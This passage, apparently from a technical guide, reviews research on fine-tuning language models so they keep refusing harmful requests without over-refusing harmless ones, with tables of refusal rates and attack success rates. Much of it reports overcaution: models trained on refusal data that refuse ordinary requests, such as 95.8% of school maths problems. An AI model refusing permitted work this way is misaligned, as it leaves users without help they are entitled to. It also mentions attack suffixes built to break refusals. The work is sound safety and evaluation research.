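
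The weights α and β need testing too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set both to 1, and Mistral still refused 60.5% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts after DER++ training. A developer who gets a similar result could try β at 0.1 and 0.3 with α unchanged, and keep the smallest value that brings ASR within the limit.

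## Avoiding refusals of harmless requests

A developer whose model refuses too much can give the safety examples less weight, but this also reduces protection. Changing the examples' content often sacrifices less of it. The evidence supports adding harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones in the buffer, and leaving the stock refusal sentence out of the responses. Most of the experiments involved teaching refusals to models that had few or none, so the effects may differ when replay is only meant to maintain existing refusals.

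### Why refusals spread

Training on one request changes the model's answers to others. Let *x* be a harmful request in the training data, *x′* some other request, and *y* a refusal. A training step that makes *y* more probable for *x* also changes its probability for *x′*, by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

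where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the model becomes readier to refuse both requests.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated this kind of overlap while training base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe refusals. They compared 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. The overlap between harmful requests and look-alikes was high and hardly changed during training. Refusals also spread to ordinary requests. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of a stock refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

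The overlap measure has no sign, so it shows that training on one request strongly affects another, but not whether it makes a refusal more likely. Better evidence comes from reducing the overlap. Before the refusal training, the team added a contrastive stage that pushed apart the model's hidden states for harmful requests and look-alikes. In a separate run, they skipped this stage and added look-alikes to the training data instead.

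| Model | Measure | Refusal training only | With look-alikes added | With contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals on OR-Bench | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| | ASR | 28% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals on OR-Bench | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| | ASR | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals on OR-Bench | 41% | 41% | 15% |
| | ASR | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The contrastive stage lowered the overlap, and over-refusal fell in all three models with little or no loss of safety. This supports the explanation. The stage also had side effects, such as a drop from 45% to 39% in Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

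Gradient overlap does not identify what harmful and harmless requests have in common. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model learns to refuse the harmless parts of a harmful request as well as the harmful ones. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet "legally and securely". They call the rewritten request a refusal trigger.

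They then trained an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version altered to stop refusing, with one-fifth of the weight on refusals and the rest on harmless data. It refused 71.4% of the triggers, up from 3.6%. When GPT-4o rewrote the triggers loosely, dropping several details, the model refused 45.4%, up from 2.0%. Refusals therefore did become more common as requests got closer to the harmful training data.

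A test in *Refuse without Refusal* shows the same effect with single words. The researchers added a refusal sentence to only about 51 of 256 safety responses, those answering requests that contained a chosen word. They did this separately for "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For all five words, the model trained to refuse requests containing that word complied less often with harmless requests containing it than any other model did. With "shoot", compliance was 72%, compared with 88% when no response had a refusal sentence. Each word had only 50 test requests, so the consistent direction is more convincing than the size of any one drop.

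Triggers cannot fully explain these refusals. When Alpaca was the harmless data, Xue and colleagues' Llama model refused 95.8% of the GSM8K school maths problems, which share almost nothing with requests for help with burglary or fraud. The model may have learned to answer requests that resembled Alpaca's and refuse all others.

### Repetitive refusals

Refusal data is also very repetitive, which makes it easy for a model to learn a stock response and overuse it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured this in about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets and 100,000 general ones. One of their measures is entropy:

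$$H_1 = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Here *p*(*w*) is the share of the text's tokens that are *w*. Text that spreads its tokens more evenly over a larger vocabulary has higher entropy. Another measure is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct.

| Responses | Entropy | Distinct two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% |
| Tülu 3, safety examples | 10.05 | 10.3% |
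| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3, general examples | 12.05 | 20.5% |

An entropy of 9.18 bits is what a text would have if it used about 580 tokens equally often. For 12.05 bits, the figure is about 4,200. The abstract gives 9.18 and 4.8% as the figures for safety data in general, but they describe only WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three. (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also drew their replay buffer from WildJailbreak.)

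This study provides weaker evidence that repetitive refusals lead to over-refusal. Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. Refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose unevenly, from 63% with no safety data to 84% at a 40% share, 86% at 50%, 81% at 70% and 97% at 100%. Something other than safety data must have caused the refusals in the model trained without it. The experiment also varied the number of refusals, not how repetitive they were.

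The team built FlowLens to look for a cause inside the model. It finds the main directions in which hidden states vary across requests and layers. As the share of safety data grew, one of these directions rotated further from its position in the model without safety data. The team then added a loss to stabilise the hidden states, and compliance on XSTest rose from 51% to 86%. The abstract describes this loss as a penalty on concentrating the variation in a few directions, but in the formula, concentration lowers the loss. Adding the loss may well reduce refusals of harmless requests, but the higher compliance does not confirm the team's explanation for them.

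*Refuse without Refusal* tests repetition more directly because it changed the opening of the refusals but kept the harmful requests and the reasons for refusing the same. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, counting partial refusals as refusals.

| Opening of each safety response | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal sentence | 61% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 56% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals | 45% |
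| None, only the reason | 29% |

A fixed greeting did nearly as much damage as a refusal sentence, and varying the refusals removed about half of the excess. Repetition therefore seems to matter more than the opening's literal meaning. This fits the earlier finding that a response's first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

### Adding benign contrast examples

The simplest remedy is to include more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado changed their 500-example buffer from 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests to 250 of each. They tested both buffers on Mistral in two task orders, using DER++, which combines supervised replay and logit distillation.

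| Measure | Order A, 70:30 | Order A, 50:50 | Order B, 70:30 | Order B, 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 58.8% | 48.0% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 17.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| ASR | 8.3% | 13.8% | 6.7% | 7.9% |

(Order A is science questions, summaries, then code. Order B is summaries, code, then science questions.)

The equal split cut OR-Bench-Hard refusals by 11 to 15 points, but the rate was still nearly four times the original model's 13.0%. The model also gave 13 more harmful answers out of 240 in one order and three more in the other. Because the buffer stayed at 500, the split replaced 100 refusals with 100 helpful answers, so either the removal or the addition could explain the result. A developer with room for a larger buffer should keep the harmful examples and add harmless ones.

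Results on XSTest changed by only four requests out of 250 in one order and two in the other. One possible reason is that the buffer's harmful requests were direct, while its harmless ones imitated the elaborate style of disguised attacks. A model could partly tell them apart by style, which would not help with XSTest's short, direct questions. But OR-Bench-Hard's requests are mostly direct too, so this does not explain why results improved more on that benchmark.

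Lu and colleagues' results also show that adding look-alikes is unreliable. When they added look-alikes from XSTest, refusals on OR-Bench fell by 19 points for the larger Qwen model, stayed the same for Llama and rose slightly for the smaller Qwen. Even on XSTest, the larger Qwen's refusals fell only from 34% to 26%.

Developers without their own contrast data can use *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which contains about 15,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with answers. Each answer distinguishes the safe reading of the request from the unsafe one, helps with the safe reading and explains the concern about the unsafe one. The team added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general instructions and trained a base Llama 3 8B. Its rate of useful answers rose from 57.4% to 98.8% on FalseReject's own test, and from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench-Hard, an outside test where the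 gain was about half as large. Safety scores were the same or slightly higher. The scoring counts cautious partial answers as useful, which favors models trained to give them.

### Matching the harmless data to the triggers

Contrast examples should work better if they contain the same harmless phrases as the buffer's harmful requests. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 of their refusal triggers, paired with helpful answers. Both runs used the same harmful examples, and both models were uncensored versions.

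| Test | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: Alpaca | Llama 3: matched | Qwen 2.5: original | Qwen 2.5: Alpaca | Qwen 2.5: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of general user requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| Refusals of maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% | 6% | 90% | 75% |
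| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 10.4% | 99.6% | 51.6% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test with about one-ninetieth as much harmless data. They also stopped the models from refusing maths problems, although none of the examples was about maths. This fits the idea that the models trained with Alpaca learned to tell two datasets apart. In the matched examples, harmful and harmless requests share the same phrasing and differ only in whether they are harmful.

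Even so, both models still refused more than half of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Refusals stayed above the original rate on nearly every test in these runs, although Xue and colleagues write that they fell below it. Safety worsened by 4 to 7 points on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests. It worsened more when the team trained Llama by reinforcement learning instead, with an attack success rate of 25.3% using matched data and 8.2% using Alpaca.

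A close match seemed to matter a great deal. When the triggers had one detail dropped, Llama refused 54.6% of the Koala requests, about as many as with Alpaca, while ASR fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. This is surprising because the missing detail could be as small as the word "legally", and the model had refused the two versions of the triggers at similar rates. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on such an exact match.

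Matched examples take little work to build. A developer has a language model remove the harm from each request in the buffer, checks that the result is harmless, and adds a helpful answer. All the figures above come from searching responses for refusal phrases, so a developer who repeats the test should use a judge model for the harmful requests.

### Pairs near the boundary

Some applications must refuse certain requests on a subject and answer others. A civics tutor, for example, should refuse to write manipulative propaganda but still explain how elections work. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs for this purpose by rewriting each harmful political request as both a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. A pair might consist of a request for messages that exploit older voters' fears and one for a summary of how campaigns reach older voters.

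They added the harmless halves of 4,986 pairs to Qwen3-8B's training data and tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, or from about 507 requests to 64. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, or from about 1,414 to 1,350. The model made roughly seven fewer needless refusals for every correct refusal it lost. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how harmful the additional 64 harmful requests it answered are.

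The figures above come from this training set, whose answers were not verified. The team later built a version in which a classifier confirmed that each response answered the request. The held-out pairs were generated with the same method as the training pairs, so the gain may be smaller on requests that real users write. The study also covers only political persuasion, and every run used one random seed.

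The source of the helpful answers separately affected refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues compared about 5,000 answers from an outside dataset with answers that Qwen3-8B had written to almost exactly the same requests. After four passes through the data, the refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% with the outside answers and 5.2% with the model's own. With a second version of the refusal data, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Harmful answers increased modestly.

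This is a form of self-distillation, and the matching loss that the team used on harmless requests suggests why it helps:

$$\sum_v p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model, *v* is a possible next token, and *y* up to position *t* is the answer so far. The written answer determines only where the two models are compared. Many comparisons on an outside answer involve text the model would rarely produce, while comparisons on its own answers are made where they affect its behaviour. But the team verified only the model's own answers, so verification may account for part of the gain.

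Verification discards any harmless request that the original model refuses, so the remaining data can preserve helpfulness but cannot teach the model to answer requests it already refused. A model such as Llama 3, which refused most of OR-Bench-Hard from the start, needs helpful answers to those requests from another source.

### Giving the reason without the refusal sentence

A developer can also change the refusals themselves. In its main experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 safety examples from the 2023 LLaMA experiment. Most safe responses in that dataset begin with a refusal sentence and then give a reason. A larger Llama model rewrote these responses into several versions, keeping as close as possible to the original wording.

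For a request about counterfeiting money, a request-specific reason begins with the fact that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties, while a generic reason refers only to "this kind of behavior". The table shows refusals on XSTest and ASR on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Safety response | Llama 3.1 8B: refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Mistral 7B: refusals | Mistral 7B: ASR |
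|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 61% | 2% | 51% | 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 52% | 2% | 44% | 1% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 40% | 4% | 40% | 2% |
| Reason only | 29% | 6% | 25% | 6% |
| Reason only, generic | 34% | 2% | 31% | 3% |
| Reason only, request-specific | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% |

Removing the refusal sentence halved over-refusal in both models, and making the reason specific reduced it further. Moving the sentence to the end instead achieved about two-thirds of the gain for Llama and less than half for Mistral. The models trained on specific reasons presumably learned more about what makes a request harmful, because their training responses named the dangerous act.

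The drawback was a few more harmful answers, most clearly from Mistral. With specific reasons, its ASR rose from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct and from 1% to 6% on AdvBench. But on four tests that included disguised attacks, average ASR was about the same with the reason alone as with the full response (20% versus 21% for Llama, and 15% versus 16% for Mistral).

No experiment in the study used these reason-only responses to protect a model that already refuses. Such a model usually has a strong habit of opening with "I cannot", and supervised replay on reasons alone would train it out of that habit. This could reduce needless refusals or remove the opening tokens that the model's safety depends on. A developer should therefore try reason-only responses in part of the replay buffer first. The evaluation also has to change, because a judge that checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count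 a reason-only response as a harmful answer.

### Why task scores miss the problem

The fine-tuning data contains thousands of task requests with helpful answers, and the task test uses more requests of the same kind, so a model can keep answering these while refusing a growing share of other requests. This explains why Mistral's over-refusal varied between replay methods while its coding score hardly changed.

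General ability tests can also miss refusals of harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama averaged 54.1% on six such tests when trained with the refusal sentence and the reason, and 53.3% with the reason alone, although its XSTest refusal rates differed by 32 points. Some tests cannot detect refusals at all. Lu and colleagues scored their multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options A to D, so a model that would have refused still received a score.

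A drop in the task score is a sign of very severe over-refusal, as with the Llama model that refused nearly all of its maths problems, but a model with a normal score may still refuse some harmless requests.

### When XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard disagree

The original Llama 3 refuses far more often on OR-Bench-Hard (72.4%) than on XSTest (4.8%), largely because OR-Bench-Hard keeps only requests that several strong models had refused. Across a fixed group of models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest and 6.2% on the full OR-Bench, so the hard subset's difficulty comes from how it was selected rather than from OR-Bench as a whole.

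A remedy can also reduce needless refusals on one test and increase them on another. Lu and colleagues tried an existing method that edits a model's hidden states to remove needless refusals. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it lowered refusals on XSTest from 27% to 19% but raised them on OR-Bench from 28% to 46%. A developer who used only XSTest would have missed the increase.

How informative each test is also depends on how often the model refused before fine-tuning. A model that already refuses three-quarters of OR-Bench-Hard has little room to get worse there, so new over-refusal shows up more clearly on XSTest. Mistral started with low refusal rates on both tests, and its rates changed more on OR-Bench-Hard. Running both tests takes little effort, but they don't replace a sample of harmless requests from the model's actual users. If the contrast examples come from one of these tests, that test can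 no longer measure the result fairly.

### Diagnosing a model that refuses too much

The following checks start with the cheapest and help identify which remedy to try.

1. Run the original model on the same harmless requests. If it refuses about as many, replay has preserved an old fault, and the buffer needs helpful answers to requests that the original model refused.

2. Read 50 of the refused requests and responses. Remove requests that are actually harmful and responses that the judge misread. Note whether the rest share particular words, subjects or formats.

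3. Test ordinary requests from outside the fine-tuning task, such as recipes and school maths. If the model refuses many of these, reduce the weight of the safety examples before changing their content.

4. Have a language model remove the harm from 50 of the buffer's harmful requests, and check the results by hand. If the fine-tuned model refuses these much more often than the original did, add matched examples. Build them from different requests in the buffer, so that the 50 remain a fair test.

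5. Count how many safety responses begin with the same five words. If most do, vary the openings or replace some responses with request-specific reasons, and use a judge model that recognises a refusal without a stock phrase.

6. If the needless refusals cluster in one subject, build harmful and harmless pairs for that subject. Have the original model write the harmless answers where it can, and verify them.

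7. Make one change at a time. When adding contrast examples, keep the number and total weight of the harmful examples fixed, so that a drop in over-refusal does not come simply from training less on refusals.

8. After each change, measure ASR on direct requests, disguised requests and the harmful halves of any pairs. Keep the change only if ASR stays within the limit set before the tests began.

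## Rewriting task answers in the model's own words

A developer can also protect refusals without replaying any, by having the model rewrite the task answers in its own words before it is trained on them. In the main test of this method, rewriting prevented between 28% and 81% of the damage to refusals of direct harmful requests, depending on the dataset. Most later studies measured general abilities instead of refusals, so rewriting is better supported as an addition to replay than as a replacement for it.

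### How rewriting works

The method comes from Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. It has four steps.

1. Show the original chat model a task question with its reference answer, and ask it to write its own response using the reference as a guide.
2. Check the result. For maths problems, the team extracted the final answer from the rewrite and compared it with the reference.
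3. If the check fails, keep the reference answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting answers with the ordinary loss. At this stage the model sees only the question.

In one Alpaca example, the task is to name three types of machine learning algorithm, and the reference answer is a single sentence listing them. Llama's rewrite opens with "I can name three types of machine learning algorithms as follows" and then describes each in a short paragraph. Maths answers changed much less. In the paper's maths example, the rewrite adds "Here is the response:" and joins three short calculations into two sentences.

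### Effects on refusals, helpfulness and the task

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with LoRA on seven datasets, once with the reference answers and once with the rewrites. They then gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, both as written and with an attack suffix, a string of text designed to break refusals. The table converts their "safe rates" into ASR.

| Fine-tuning data | Direct: reference answers | Direct: rewrites | With suffix: reference answers | With suffix: rewrites |
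|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (function calls) | 1.7% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 17.9% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| MagiCoder (code) | 3.3% | 2.1% | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| Alpaca | 13.5% | 3.8% | 47.3% | 13.8% |
| Dolly | 18.3% | 3.7% | 73.5% | 27.3% |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 18.7% | 5.6% | 41.9% | 21.9% |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 8.5% | 4.0% | 38.5% | 12.5% |

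Before fine-tuning, the model's ASR was 0.2% on direct requests and 11.2% with the suffix. Rewriting lowered ASR in every comparison. It helped most on Alpaca and Dolly and least on GSM8K, where the model still answered 67 of the 520 direct requests, compared with one before fine-tuning. Rewriting may have helped less there because the maths rewrites stay close to the references. Wrong rewrites also revert to the reference, so some of the GSM8K answers did not change.

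Rewriting the answers also lowered ASR in three further tests. When the team fine-tuned all of the model's weights on GSM8K, ASR with the suffix was 62.7% with reference answers and 36.5% with rewrites. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 11.7% and 5.6%. For Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on function calls, they were 20.2% and 3.8%.

Yang and colleagues scored refusals by keyword matching, so a maths-tuned model that replies to a harmful request with a meaningless calculation would count as complying. They also did not measure over-refusal, so the rewrites may have preserved needless refusals along with useful ones.

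Helpfulness recovered more fully than safety. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to general requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The original Llama won 66.0% of these comparisons. It won 23.4% after fine-tuning on GSM8K's reference answers and 66.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones. Style probably explains part of this gap, since models trained on terse maths solutions tend to answer everything tersely and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers.

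Rewriting the answers didn't impair learning. Accuracy on function calls rose from 19.6% to 34.8% with reference answers and to 36.6% with rewrites. Maths accuracy rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with reference answers and to 34.4% with rewrites. On code, reference answers did better by one problem out of 164. Rewriting also better preserved skills other than the one being trained. Training on function calls lowered the maths score to 21.5% with reference answers, but only to 29.1% with rewrites.

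### Why rewording the answers could protect refusals

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to a "distribution gap" between the answers in the dataset and those the model would naturally give. The wider this gap is, the more training has to change the weights to close it. Rewriting the answers in the model's own words narrows the gap before training begins.

The loss for a single token shows how this works. If the model gives the target token a probability of *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score *h* is

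$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial h} = -(1 - p)$$

A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets almost the maximum push, while one at 82% gets less than a fifth of the maximum. The invented numbers below illustrate what rewriting the Alpaca answer might do.

| | Reference answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "Three" | "I" |
| Log-probability of first token | −4.6 (1%) | −0.2 (82%) |
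| Push on first token's score | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Average log-probability per token | −2.1 | −0.5 |

(An average of −2.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12%, and −0.5 to about 61%.)

If Qi and colleagues are right that harmless data weaken refusals by disturbing the model's usual openings, the first token matters most. Rewriting the task answers in the model's own words restores those openings, so it could protect refusals even though the training data contain no harmful requests.

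Some tokens in the rewritten answer should remain unlikely, because a model that already assigns high probability to every token has nothing left to learn from it. Ideally, rewriting changes only the style to match the model's own and keeps unfamiliar content, such as a function name the model would not have chosen. The token probabilities must be measured with only the question in the prompt, because almost any restatement is likely when the prompt also includes the reference answer.

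To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues varied the share of answers they rewrote. As the share rose, the weights moved less from their original values, scores on safety, maths and helpfulness improved, and the fine-tuned model's responses became more similar to the original model's. The similarity is weak evidence for the explanation because they measured it on AdvBench. The original model refuses nearly all of those requests, so similar responses mostly show that the fine-tuned model still refuses. The change in the weights is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the responses contain.

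### When a model's own answers still cause forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote entirely by itself can still cause considerable forgetting, so the distribution gap isn't the whole explanation. They sampled five answers per question from the original model, without showing it a reference answer, and kept the correct ones for fine-tuning. They compared this with fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples new answers at every step and earns a reward for correct ones. The table shows the average number of points the models lost on tests other than the one they were training for.

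| Model | Training task | Larger model's answers | Own answers, sampled once | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
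| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six rows, the model's own answers caused more forgetting than another model's. Chen and colleagues argue that a model is protected by on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model in its current state. Answers from the original model are on-policy only at the start of training, because after a few hundred updates the model will have changed.

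They also ruled out two other explanations for the success of reinforcement learning. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made little difference in most tests. Switching to a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare several answers to the same question also made little difference, although the models learned less with it.

A small simulation shows why on-policy data might help. It represents a model's behaviour as a probability distribution with two peaks, a large one for old skills and a small one for the new task. Training on outside examples of the new task moves probability from the large peak to the new target, while training on the model's own samples mostly shifts the small peak and leaves the large one in place. But when the distribution had only one peak, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than training on outside examples, and when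 the new target was far away, it caused forgetting even with two peaks. A task very unlike anything the model already does may therefore cause forgetting under any of these methods.

The results also don't fully fit the distribution-gap explanation. Across models, methods and tasks, the distance between the fine-tuned and original models correlated with the amount of forgetting at only 0.52. On general knowledge, Llama changed less when it trained on its own answers than when it trained on the larger model's, yet it forgot more.

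This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues directly, since their model saw a reference answer and Chen's did not. The small models in Chen's experiments also trained at a high learning rate, and a lower one reduced both the forgetting and the task gain. The practical lesson is to refresh the answers. When Chen and colleagues regenerated them at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models reached similar task accuracy with little or no forgetting. (Over many rounds, regenerating answers can cause a slow decline of its own.)

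These tests included refusals, but the published results don't show them separately. Two of the five tests behind each average loss were safety benchmarks, and the other three covered skills such as maths. Reinforcement learning's average loss was near zero, which suggests that refusals held up, but gains on the other tests could hide a drop in safety.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

Rewriting an answer in the model's own words can introduce errors. One example in Yang and colleagues' paper is an answer from the LIMA dataset about slicing lists in Python. The reference answer is correct, but the rewrite describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second-to-last, and `a[1:3:2]` as returning the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only the one at position 1. The final-answer check works for maths problems but can't catch mistakes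 like these in open-ended answers.

A rewrite can also break the required format. In another example, the task asks for a function call as a single string. Llama copies the call correctly but then adds a paragraph explaining it, which could crash a program that expects only the call.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, added several steps to catch altered answers.

1. The original model rewrites each answer, as before.
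2. A separate model turns the reference and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.8, the developer keeps the reference.
3. Otherwise, another language model merges the reference and the rewrite into one answer.
4. Several judge models score the merged answer against the reference for missing content and invented facts. If the average is below 0.8 out of 1, the merging model tries again, and the best attempt goes into the training set.
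5. During fine-tuning, the model learns from the merged answers and also writes its own answers to the same questions. A second loss pulls its token probabilities on those answers towards those of the original model, which sees the merged answer as a hint.

The team tested RAFT on three small models in five subject areas, with about 2,000 questions per area, and compared it with Yang's rewriting, among other methods. The table gives averages over the five areas. The general score comes from MS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

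| Model | Measure | Original model | Reference answers | Rewriting only | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Subject accuracy | 10.6% | 12.8% | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| | General score | 68.0% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Subject accuracy | 7.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| | General score | 46.0% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Subject accuracy | 11.6% | 17.1% | 17.4% | 21.6% |
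| | General score | 52.5% | 31.5% | 33.6% | 43.2% |

Rewriting alone gave nearly the same results as ordinary fine-tuning, whereas it produced large gains in the 2024 experiments. The models were smaller and found the questions hard, so their rewrites may have been worse. Li and colleagues also trained at a much lower learning rate, so the unfamiliar style of the original answers did less damage for rewriting to prevent.

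They attribute an important part of the gain to the similarity filter. On questions about culture, SmolLM3 scored 19.7% with a threshold of 0.8 and 13.3% with no filter. But the percentages imply a test of only about 60 questions, so the difference is about four answers. At a threshold of 1.0, where every answer reverts to the reference, the two reported scores are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning. That run may have left out the second loss, and if so, the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

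A test that adds the parts one at a time provides better evidence. For SmolLM3, training on merged answers with the ordinary loss raised subject accuracy by only one or two points in each of three areas, and adding the second loss raised it by another three to five. The merged answers helped general ability more, accounting for most of the gain in two of the three areas.

The filter can miss small errors that change an answer's meaning, because changing "10 mg" to "100 mg", or dropping the word "not", hardly affects the overall similarity of two long answers. The judges should catch some of these errors. Merging also works against the goal of keeping answers in the model's own words, because a different model writes the final text and its style may be further from that of the model in training.

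### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Rewriting produces a fixed set of answers before training. On-policy self-distillation instead has the model write new answers throughout training and corrects them token by token. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a version that needs only questions and reference answers. (They call it Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT, the same name that Yang and colleagues gave to rewriting.)

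At each step, the current model, or "student", answers a question without help. A "teacher", which is nearly the same model, sees the question along with the reference answer as an example. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

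Here *x* is the question, *c* is the reference answer, *y* is the student's answer, *v* is a possible next token, *q* is the teacher and *p* is the student. The loss resembles logit distillation on replayed requests, but it applies to task questions, and the target comes from a model that has seen the answer. (The team's theory uses the same expression with *p* and *q* swapped. This version worked better in practice.)

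Suppose the student starts to call the wrong function. The teacher has been given an example with the right call, so it assigns a low probability to the wrong function's name and a high probability to the right one. At tokens where the example makes no difference, the student's and teacher's probabilities are nearly the same, so the update is small.

The method depends on the teacher learning from the example without simply copying it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% when it had seen the example. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an ordinary fine-tuned model did, at a distance of 0.68 compared with 1.26. (The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.)

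On science questions, tool use and medical questions, this method learned the new task better than ordinary fine-tuning and lost little general ability. The team also tried training on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher, which beat ordinary fine-tuning on tool use but did worse than on-policy training. This fits Chen's finding that fresh answers matter.

Training was stable when the original model served as a fixed teacher, but the student learned less. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. A moving average of the student's recent weights worked best. It may be a poorer choice for preserving refusals, though, because nothing stops the teacher from drifting away from the original model along with the student. RAFT keeps the original model as its teacher.

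Shenfeld and colleagues also found that student models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", even when they had been given no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens fixed this. The same change would stop task data from directly training the tokens where refusals begin, so it might also protect refusals, but the team did not test this.

### Facts the model does not yet know

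A model learns new facts poorly by writing answers without help. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhu, An and colleagues tested this with 400 questions about news from after the models' training data ended. They trained on reworded versions of the questions and tested on the originals. They also proposed a simpler method in which the teacher still sees the reference answer, but both models give their probabilities along the reference instead of along an answer the student wrote, so the reference replaces the sampled *y* in the formula above. Training is faster because the student doesn't have to write answers.

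| Model | Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy self-distillation | Teacher along the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | News questions | 1.5% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 38.0% |
| | General tests | 64.4% | 57.4% | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | News questions | 1.0% | 35.5% | 7.8% | 38.8% |
| | General tests | 62.0% | 54.7% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News questions | 0.3% | 48.3% | 5.8% | 45.8% |
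| | General tests | 66.0% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 61.9% |

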